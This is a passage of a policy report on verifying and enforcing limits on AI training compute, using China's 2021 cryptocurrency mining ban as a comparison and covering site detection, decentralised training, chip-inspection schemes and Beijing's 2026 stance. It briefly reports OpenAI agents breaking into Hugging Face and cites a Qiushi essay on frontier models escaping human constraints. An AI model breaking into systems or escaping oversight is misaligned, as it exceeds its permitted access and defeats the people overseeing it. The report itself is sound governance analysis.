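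According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### How small can a site be before it blends in?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) work out how visible AI sites of different sizes would be. They measure size in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its top speed relative to Nvidia's H100, and assume that each H100-equivalent draws about one kilowatt.

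A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have such equipment. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Sites using Huawei's chips would be somewhat easier to spot, because Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume.

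Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. This figure rests on one test, in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four sites are too few to confirm the limit, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the test didn't involve owners who were trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined owner might conceal 10,000 H100-equivalents, and they can't entirely rule out 100,000.

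A government searching its own territory can also use electricity meters, but these identify AI chips no better than they identify mining rigs. In countries where mining is legal, a steady 10-megawatt load could be a bitcoin mine. The United States had 137 known mining sites in 2024, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. Recognising a building as a data centre also doesn't show what it is used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers satellite images unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others.

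Whether small sites matter depends on where a rule draws the line. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computing, from 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the most lenient. Suppose the chips achieve 30% of their top speed, as Epoch assumes for a large data centre:

| Site | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
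|---|---|---|
| Horinger (81,000 H100-equivalents) | 6 hours | 8 months |
| One container (100 H100-equivalents) | 6 months | More than 500 years |

Under the most lenient limit, a government could ignore containers and watch a few dozen big campuses. The strictest would require monitoring groups of as few as 16 H100s, which draw about as much power as five bitcoin rigs, so the government would have to find the containers too. Inspectors would then face much the same search they failed at with small miners.

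The limit may also have to be lowered over time. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a limit that covers only huge sites could later miss dangerous models trained at smaller ones.

### Training across distant sites

AI training no longer has to happen in one place. Companies can link large campuses with dedicated fibre, but this does little to hide the training. Volunteers have trained smaller models over the ordinary internet, which makes training much harder to detect.

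Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The links would add less than 1% to construction costs and at most 5% to the training time. Nvidia has already tested training across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. But the smallest of the 23 sites would draw 300 megawatts, nearly twice as much as Horinger. Epoch sees spreading training across sites as a way to get round power shortages, and expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get one.

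Researchers have made it practical to train models over the internet by having the machines exchange much less data. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model trained this way that has 72 billion weights and performs about as well as conventionally trained models of similar scale. Avraham and colleagues trained a model of 8.6 billion weights in 40 days on 330 contributing machines, most with consumer graphics cards. Their system was 63% as efficient as a data centre, so it needed about 60% more computing for the same job.

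These models are far smaller than the leading ones. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training data. That is around a thousandth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. In December 2025 Epoch calculated that the computing used for training over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest runs. At those rates internet training would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch doubted it would happen so soon, because volunteer networks would struggle to gather enough chips. Both 2026 models took less computing than the largest internet run Epoch had already counted, so they give no reason to dismiss that doubt.

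A secret version would be harder still. An organisation would need 34 sites of 5 megawatts each to match Horinger, or more than 50 if it lost as much efficiency as Avraham and colleagues did. It would have to obtain tens of thousands of chips unnoticed and trust the staff at every site. It would also need much faster internet connections than miners do. Avraham and colleagues designed their system for links of hundreds of megabits a second, thousands of times the average traffic of a mining address in Jiangsu. If the network were open instead, a regulator could join it like anyone else and presumably see some of the other members' addresses.

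*Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that spreading training across many sites weakens any method that looks for large ones, but argues that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose the training.

### Running a finished model

Using a trained model is much more like mining than training one is. Each copy can run on one server, or a small group of them, and answer questions independently of other copies. A company can therefore spread copies over many sites, as long as each has a decent internet connection. Small models can run on a single graphics card at home, where neither the electricity meter nor a satellite would show anything unusual.

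Some of the work of training splits up just as easily. Developers now often improve a model by having it attempt many problems, then adjusting its weights to favour the answers that scored well. Different machines can generate those attempts separately. Epoch AI describes a project by the company Prime Intellect that used more than 800 machines for this over the internet, with the machines that generated attempts doing four times as much computing as those that updated the model. A company that does more of its training this way needs to do less of it at one big site.

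Companies still build large sites for running models. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, to answer users' requests rather than to train models. The whole project is meant to reach gigawatt scale, so Chinese officials would have no trouble finding it.

However, closing such a site might achieve less than closing a mine. After the 2021 ban, miners spent months shipping rigs and waiting for power. An AI company with spare capacity abroad could send its users' requests there almost immediately, without moving any chips. For this reason, George and colleagues expect AI's emissions to be very mobile, even though the data centres are not.

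### Chips with many lawful uses

An inspector who finds a bitcoin ASIC running knows that somebody is mining. But GPUs are used to render films, run games and analyse data as well as for AI, and an AI data centre may train one model while serving another. A government could shut down the whole building, but that would also stop the permitted work.

To allow one and stop the other, inspectors would need to know what the chips are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which every chip sits in a monitored building, with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure its power use and network traffic. Inspectors would also rerun samples of the owner's declared work to check that the results match. If doubts remained, they would switch the chips off and keep checking that they stayed off. Much of this technology is unfinished, but switching the chips off is reliable because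 an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point, and China's mining ban needed no more sophisticated method.

Ethereum's switch away from mining in September 2022 gives some idea of what owners do with GPUs when one use disappears. George and colleagues found that mining of several other currencies immediately jumped by a total of 245 trillion attempts a second. Ethereum's own rate had been about 830 trillion, so they conclude that reuse of the machines undid roughly 30% of the energy saving.

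The 30% is a ratio of hash rates, not a measurement of electricity, and George and colleagues call it a rough approximation because the currencies use different puzzles. It also includes 60 trillion attempts a second on Litecoin and Dogecoin, which people mine with ASICs, so that part can't have come from Ethereum's GPUs. Without those two currencies, the figure is 22%. Ethereum Classic, whose puzzle is the closest to Ethereum's, accounts for 17% by itself.

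*The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2025) found more reuse. It estimates that at the peak, at least 41% of Ethereum's computing power had moved to other currencies. Some of it didn't stay long. CoinDesk (2022) reported that by November, Ethereum Classic's hash rate had fallen back because many miners could no longer make money.

The size of the energy saving is uncertain too. George and colleagues estimate that American electricity use fell by 6.8 to 16.6 gigawatts at the switch, but DSHR's Blog (2022) quotes estimates of 2.4 to 8.9 gigawatts for Ethereum mining worldwide. Even the lowest American figure would mean that most of the world's Ethereum mining was in the United States, and the highest is impossible because it exceeds every worldwide estimate. Something else probably reduced demand at about the same time.

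Lower revenue limited how many GPUs could switch to mining smaller currencies. Ethereum had been paying miners about $22 million a day, and the smaller currencies paid far less. AI chips have many more paying uses, so if a government banned only large training runs, owners would probably use most of their chips for something else.

That would defeat a ban meant to save electricity. It would matter less to a government that only wanted to prevent large training runs, since a chip answering users' questions isn't training a new model. But the owner could switch it back to training at any time, so inspectors would have to keep watching.

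### No public count

AI has no equivalent of bitcoin's hash rate. A training run leaves no public record while it is happening, and a company that keeps the finished model to itself may never reveal that the run took place.

Outsiders have to count chips and buildings instead. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has found the buildings for only 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think the owners of about a million chips may remain unknown. If those chips are as fast as H100s, their combined capacity is more than ten times Horinger's, though they are unlikely to all be in one place.

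China's government publishes some totals for computing power. According to Trivium China (2026), Inner Mongolia has 277 exaflops of AI computing (277 billion billion operations a second), about 17% of the national total, which implies roughly 1,600 exaflops nationwide. Such totals may leave out smuggled chips, and they don't show what anyone uses the machines for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know that either unless it requires sellers to identify their customers.

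If China ordered its companies to stop training large models, satellites could confirm that the cooling fans at Huawei's Horinger site had stopped. But if Huawei used the chips there to answer users' questions instead, the fans would keep turning, and the images would look much the same as if it were still training models.

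## Would Beijing enforce a limit on AI computing in the same way?

Beijing could probably shut down China's large AI data centres about as fast as it shut down the big mines, because the state controls the grid and the buildings are easy to find. It is much harder to judge whether Beijing would want to do this and how long it would keep them off. The mining ban is good evidence that Chinese officials can carry out a sudden halt once the leadership orders one. It also suggests that a lasting ban would be hard to maintain, and it provides almost no evidence about a cap that lets some AI work continue.

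George and colleagues compare mining with AI, but their subject is emissions, and they think banning carbon-intensive digital industries is often "infeasible or economically unwise". Arguments about an AI agreement are therefore mostly inferred from what happened to the miners.

### Grounds for optimism

Beijing enforced the mining ban quickly. Sichuan's mines lost power 30 days after a committee's statement addressed mining in a single clause. Beijing needed no new law, and provincial officials who had tolerated mining for years complied. An AI halt would involve far fewer sites than the mining ban did.

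State ownership of the grid made the mining ban easier to enforce. The company that supplied power to Sichuan's mines also drew up the list of suspected mines and helped cut them off. An American president who wanted the same result would have to work through private utilities and would very soon end up in court.

Beijing can also hold officials accountable for results. In 2021 Inner Mongolia threatened to report officials to corruption investigators if they sheltered miners, and since February 2026 each provincial government has been "fully responsible" for mining on its territory. A provincial governor could not plausibly claim to be unaware of a campus as large as Huawei's at Horinger.

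China gave up a large industry when it banned mining. It had 44% of the world's bitcoin mining and nearly all the companies that made the machines. At bitcoin's April 2021 price, its miners were taking in about $9.4 billion a year. IFLR's *China’s cryptocurrency regulations will propel similar regulations globally* interpreted the order as a sign of determination, because it came from a State Council committee and targeted mining directly. Beijing has also stopped more valuable ventures at short notice. In 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments giant, days before trading was due to start, after its founder Jack Ma criticised financial regulation in public.

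### Why AI is a harder thing to give up

Mining was expendable because it employed few people and produced an asset that Beijing didn't want its citizens to hold. After the national notices, the NDRC and the commerce ministry proposed labelling mining an "outdated" industry in the list of sectors where China restricts investment, according to Forkast's *China to ‘outdate’ crypto mining industry with more restrictions*.

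Beijing banned cryptocurrency mining, but it is investing heavily in AI. Caixin reported in October 2026 that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (more than $8 billion) had made its first investments, and that state lenders had finished placing 800 billion yuan of policy finance aimed at the digital economy, AI and other fields. A government spending on this scale has a good deal to lose from a limit on AI computing. China is also competing with the United States over AI in a way it wasn't over bitcoin mining in 2021. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing doesn't seem to have minded when American companies took over much of the mining business after the ban, but it would surely mind if the same happened with AI.

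China also made no commitment to other countries when it banned mining. It acted for its own reasons, including energy targets and financial risk, and when some of those reasons faded, it could relax enforcement without breaking a promise. A treaty would require China to keep enforcing a rule after its domestic reasons had gone. The mining case doesn't show China doing this, since enforcement slackened within about a year and the industry grew back in places with surplus electricity.

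The Chinese agencies that announced the ban enforced it for a summer, so they had the means and, for a while, the will. *Assessing China's Crypto Ban Three Years Later*, published by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours bitcoin, assumes otherwise when it asks why several agencies would announce a ban that they lacked the will or the means to enforce.

Local governments would be less cooperative about AI. Inner Mongolia was the keenest enforcer in 2021, when mines were keeping it from meeting its energy target. It now has about a sixth of China's AI computing power, and DeepSeek plans a huge site there. If Beijing ordered AI data centres to close, Inner Mongolia would be in the position Sichuan was in in 2021, with much more money at stake.

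### How a treaty could fail inside China

In 2025 a critic examined whether *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would work under China's system of government. The proposal begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI models. Each country would have an independent regulator that licenses AI development, largely according to how much computing power a model's training uses. The regulator could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute people and dissolve companies. The critic found four places where this could fail in China. The critique doesn't discuss the mining ban, but the ban is a fair test of most of its claims.

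A Chinese regulator can't resist the party or the companies it favours. The critic imagines a regulator that follows the treaty at first but later, under pressure from AI labs and local officials, lets through the occasional underreported training run or rigged safety test. The two lead AI regulators, the Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry, already enforce rules through selective campaigns.

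The mining record only partly supports this. The shutdown worked even though nobody involved in it was independent. Independence would have mattered later, after the campaign ended, when no agency had both the job of looking for mines and the standing to embarrass a province that had stopped looking.

The critic suggests giving up on independence and aiming for competence, transparency and outside oversight, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects alongside Chinese regulators. That is sensible, but China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so it chooses which civilian facilities to open to the IAEA. A limit on AI computing would achieve little if China could choose which data centres to declare.

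Local officials have reason to shield a successful lab, because they win promotion through growth, investment and prestige. The critic cites as a precedent the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, when officials in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

The evidence from mining supports this point better than any of the others. Sichuan waited four weeks to act, a city party secretary had passed off a giant mine as a cloud computing business, and somebody in Xinjiang was supplying new mines with land and power in 2025. The proposed remedy, central inspection, has been tried to some extent. Inspectors reportedly went to Xinjiang in December 2025, and about 20 of the country's estimated 145 EH/s appears to have stayed offline afterwards. Inspections therefore help, but one visit is not enough to end mining.

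The critic also proposes that the treaty offer local governments equipment, training and standard procedures, which would let outsiders monitor them without giving offense. Nobody tried anything like this with mining.

In the critic's scenario, a lab evades the legal limit by training several models that each stay below it, partly on black-market chips, and then merging them into a much more capable one. The lab's internal review board approves the paperwork, and the regulator doesn't investigate further. The merging step is speculative, but the worry about evasion is reasonable because Chinese technology companies compete fiercely on thin margins and have often broken rules to get ahead.

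Miners evaded the ban, and CoinGeek's *China Gansu province warns against BTC mining in national data centers* reports that some set up in abandoned factories. But the companies with the most to lose, such as BIT Mining and Bit Digital, both listed in New York, moved their machines out of China or sold them. The owners of big AI sites look more like those two companies than like a small village miner, because they have shareholders, foreign customers and executives whom the police can find.

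The mining evidence casts doubt on one of the proposed remedies. The critic hopes that party committees inside companies and research institutes could help enforce a treaty, and cites research linking party involvement in food safety with more transparent regulation. But when Zhejiang searched state-owned bodies for miners in 2021, 21 of the 48 people it punished worked for such bodies or for the party. Party committees evidently didn't stop them. The committees might do better if Beijing told them to watch for one specific thing, such as a large undeclared training run.

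The critic considers defection by China's leadership the biggest danger. Countries tend to leave treaties that no longer suit them, as North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. China depends on foreign chips for now, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the countries that make them. Once it can make enough good chips of its own, it will have less to lose by cheating. The critic would counter this with sanctions for leaving and rewards for staying, including access to advanced chips and a share of the profits from safe AI.

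The mining ban provides no evidence on this point, because China had no treaty to break. Recent trade policy is more informative. The United States tightened its chip restrictions again on 16 November 2026 and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that China can buy with a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they build up their own supply. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If so, better chips would still be a valuable reward, but Washington would have to be willing to offer them.

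Even so, the critic doesn't conclude that a deal with China is hopeless, and suspects that the United States and its leading labs may currently be the bigger obstacle.

### A halt, a ban and a cap

People who ask whether China would enforce a limit on AI computing may mean quite different limits, and the mining ban is much more relevant to some than to others.

| Commitment | What enforcement requires | Closest experience with mining |
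|---|---|---|
| Sudden halt | A clear order, a list of sites, control of the power supply | At least four-fifths of mining stopped within about six weeks |
| Lasting ban | Routine inspection, control of new chips, local officials with a reason to comply | Mining went from 40 EH/s in January 2022 to an estimated 145 in late 2025 |
| Cap that permits some uses | Knowledge of what the chips are computing, and a way to share out the allowance | None, though energy targets are a rough parallel |

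China halted cryptocurrency mining suddenly in 2021, and it could plausibly do the same to AI computing in an emergency. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* notes that the national emergency plan of 2025 put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. If a Chinese model were attacking power stations, the government could plausibly order a halt within hours, and the grid companies would know how to carry it out.

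However, a partial halt that was enough for mining might not be enough for AI. If a tenth of the mines kept running, they used a tenth of the electricity, and Beijing could still call the campaign a success. A tenth of China's reported AI computing power is about 160 exaflops, at least as much as Horinger has. If the chips supplying it were all in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the most lenient limit campaigners have proposed, in eight months or less. But chips that escaped a first sweep would most likely be scattered over hundreds of small sites, where they would be much less useful for training.

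A lasting ban requires the kind of work that Chinese officials did badly. In 2021 Jiang, interviewed by Forkast, predicted that mining would continue with fewer huge farms and more small and medium ones. That was roughly right for the first year or two, but by 2025 some of the farms were large again.

Although mining continued in China after the ban, the country's share of world mining fell from 44% to about 12%, and five years later no Chinese company can openly build a mine, borrow for one or list one on a stock exchange. Training a leading AI model takes billions of dollars and hundreds of specialists, so a ban that only drove this work into hiding would slow it far more than the 2021 ban slowed mining. A ban on AI that some developers evaded could still be worth having, depending on how dangerous their work was.

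A ban on AI training would also need control over new chips. Beijing did not restrict sales of mining machines until February 2026, when it barred manufacturers from selling them in China. It would have to act much sooner with AI chips, and doing so would restrict Huawei, which it has spent years protecting from American sanctions.

The mining ban is least useful as a guide to enforcing a cap on AI computing. Officials never had to let some mining continue, so they never had to measure how much was taking place. The NDRC did tell them to leave cloud computing and big data alone, which in practice let miners pose as those kinds of businesses.

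China's energy targets are a closer parallel. Beijing gives each province a limit, the province divides it among its industries, and the NDRC checks the results. A national allowance of AI computing might work in much the same way. The targets did make Inner Mongolia act, but only after it had missed the one for 2020, and in 2021 nine other provinces received the NDRC's most serious warning. Provinces seem to have let consumption rise until the figures were embarrassing, then cut whatever they could most easily do without. If a province managed its AI allowance that way, a forbidden training run might finish before anyone added up the computing used.

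### What could outsiders see?

Anyone with an internet connection, including the American government, could tell without Beijing's help that Chinese mines had closed in 2021. Block times showed the drop in mining within days, and the Chinese government had no way to alter them. The electricity figures were less dependable because they came from the Chinese state, which could have stopped publishing them.

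A foreign government that signed an AI agreement with China would have less information than Beijing. It could watch big sites by satellite, track imports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and listen to defectors and whistleblowers. These methods might be enough to verify a halt and work fairly well for a lasting ban on big sites. They would be nearly useless for verifying a cap, because satellite images can't show whether a site is doing permitted computing or forbidden training.

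Proposals for verifying a cap therefore rely on access that China would have to grant. One scheme, which the researcher Yonadav Shavit set out in 2023, works in three steps:

1. Each AI chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. Inspectors pick chips at random, and the owner has to account for the fingerprints by handing over the records of the training run they came from.
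3. The inspectors repeat part of that run on their own machines to check that the records are genuine, and work out from them how much computing the whole run took.

Random picking keeps the work manageable. If a secret run uses a fraction f of the chips and inspectors check n of them, the chance that they pick at least one chip from that run is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Inspectors need 60 checks for a 95% chance of detecting a run that uses 5% of a country's chips, and about 3,000 for one that uses 0.1%. That is a lot of visits, but a treaty organisation could manage it.

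The arithmetic works only if every chip is on the list, because smuggled chips and chips that left a Chinese factory uncounted can't be picked. The logging also has to be hard to tamper with, and Huawei would have to build it into its products. The critic of *A Narrow Path* makes the same complaint about technical fixes in general, which need honest work from data centre operators, chipmakers and officials, so the political problem remains.

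If China agreed to random inspections and then refused one at a particular building, other governments would at least know to watch that building by satellite. They had no right to request inspections when China banned cryptocurrency mining.

China would want the same access in return. Its leaders would have to believe that American companies had stopped too, and those companies own more chips, in more countries, than China's do. American labs may dislike Chinese inspectors at least as much as Beijing dislikes American ones.

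### Beijing's position in late 2026

Chinese leaders say that AI must stay under human control. They haven't said that anyone should use less computing to build it.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI and continued limits on chip sales to China. He wrote that pacing AI would require China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry responded to the second proposal, and its spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Beijing was never likely to welcome a slowdown proposed by someone who wanted China to stay behind during it.

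Ten days later, Xi Jinping told Trump at the White House that the two countries should keep discussing AI's risks and work together to prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The two leaders agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

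Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence, in which Xi calls for coordination against safety risks. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". The only guardrail anyone has described in detail is that humans should take part in major military decisions. A government can promise that without switching off any chips, and outsiders would have great trouble checking whether it kept the promise.

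China still has no comprehensive AI law, but the NDRC, the agency that led the action against mining, announced on 3 November that it would speed up work on one. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the agency's high-technology department, also promised safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle, Caixin reported. Such standards could one day include a limit on training, but the rules Wang described would govern particular uses of AI. Wang also mentioned computing power, alongside data and algorithms, as something that legislation should help to secure. So far, the NDRC treats AI computing as something China needs more of.

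The strongest warning came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. An essay under the byline Qing Yuan said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people didn't intend and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view. The *Qiushi* website ran the passage again on 27 November, so the editors were evidently comfortable with it.

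The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wants "red lines" for safety but doesn't say where to draw them, and wants room for industry to experiment. Qing Yuan also believes every country should choose its own way of regulating AI, which would make foreign inspections harder to negotiate. The essay's proposals for cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Its complaint about computing power is that poor countries have too little of it.

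Zhong Yan (2026) was blunter in an earlier commentary on the journal's website, written after OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July. Zhong accepted that loss of control was a real risk but wrote that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer. Zhong also criticised Europe for regulating too strictly and the United States for paying too little attention to safety.

Chinese companies don't appear to expect a limit either. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI self-improvement "a very plain idea".

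Beijing's approach to AI computing could change quickly, as its approach to mining did. Provinces were closing mines within weeks of the May 2021 order, which much of the cryptocurrency market had taken for another empty warning. Hong Kong's Bitcoin Association had joked that it was "customary" for the central bank to ban bitcoin in every boom, according to IFLR. An essay in *Qiushi* carries much less weight than a State Council order. An instruction from the State Council or the NDRC that gave provinces a deadline for dealing with large training runs would be more serious, but there was no public sign of one in early December 2026.
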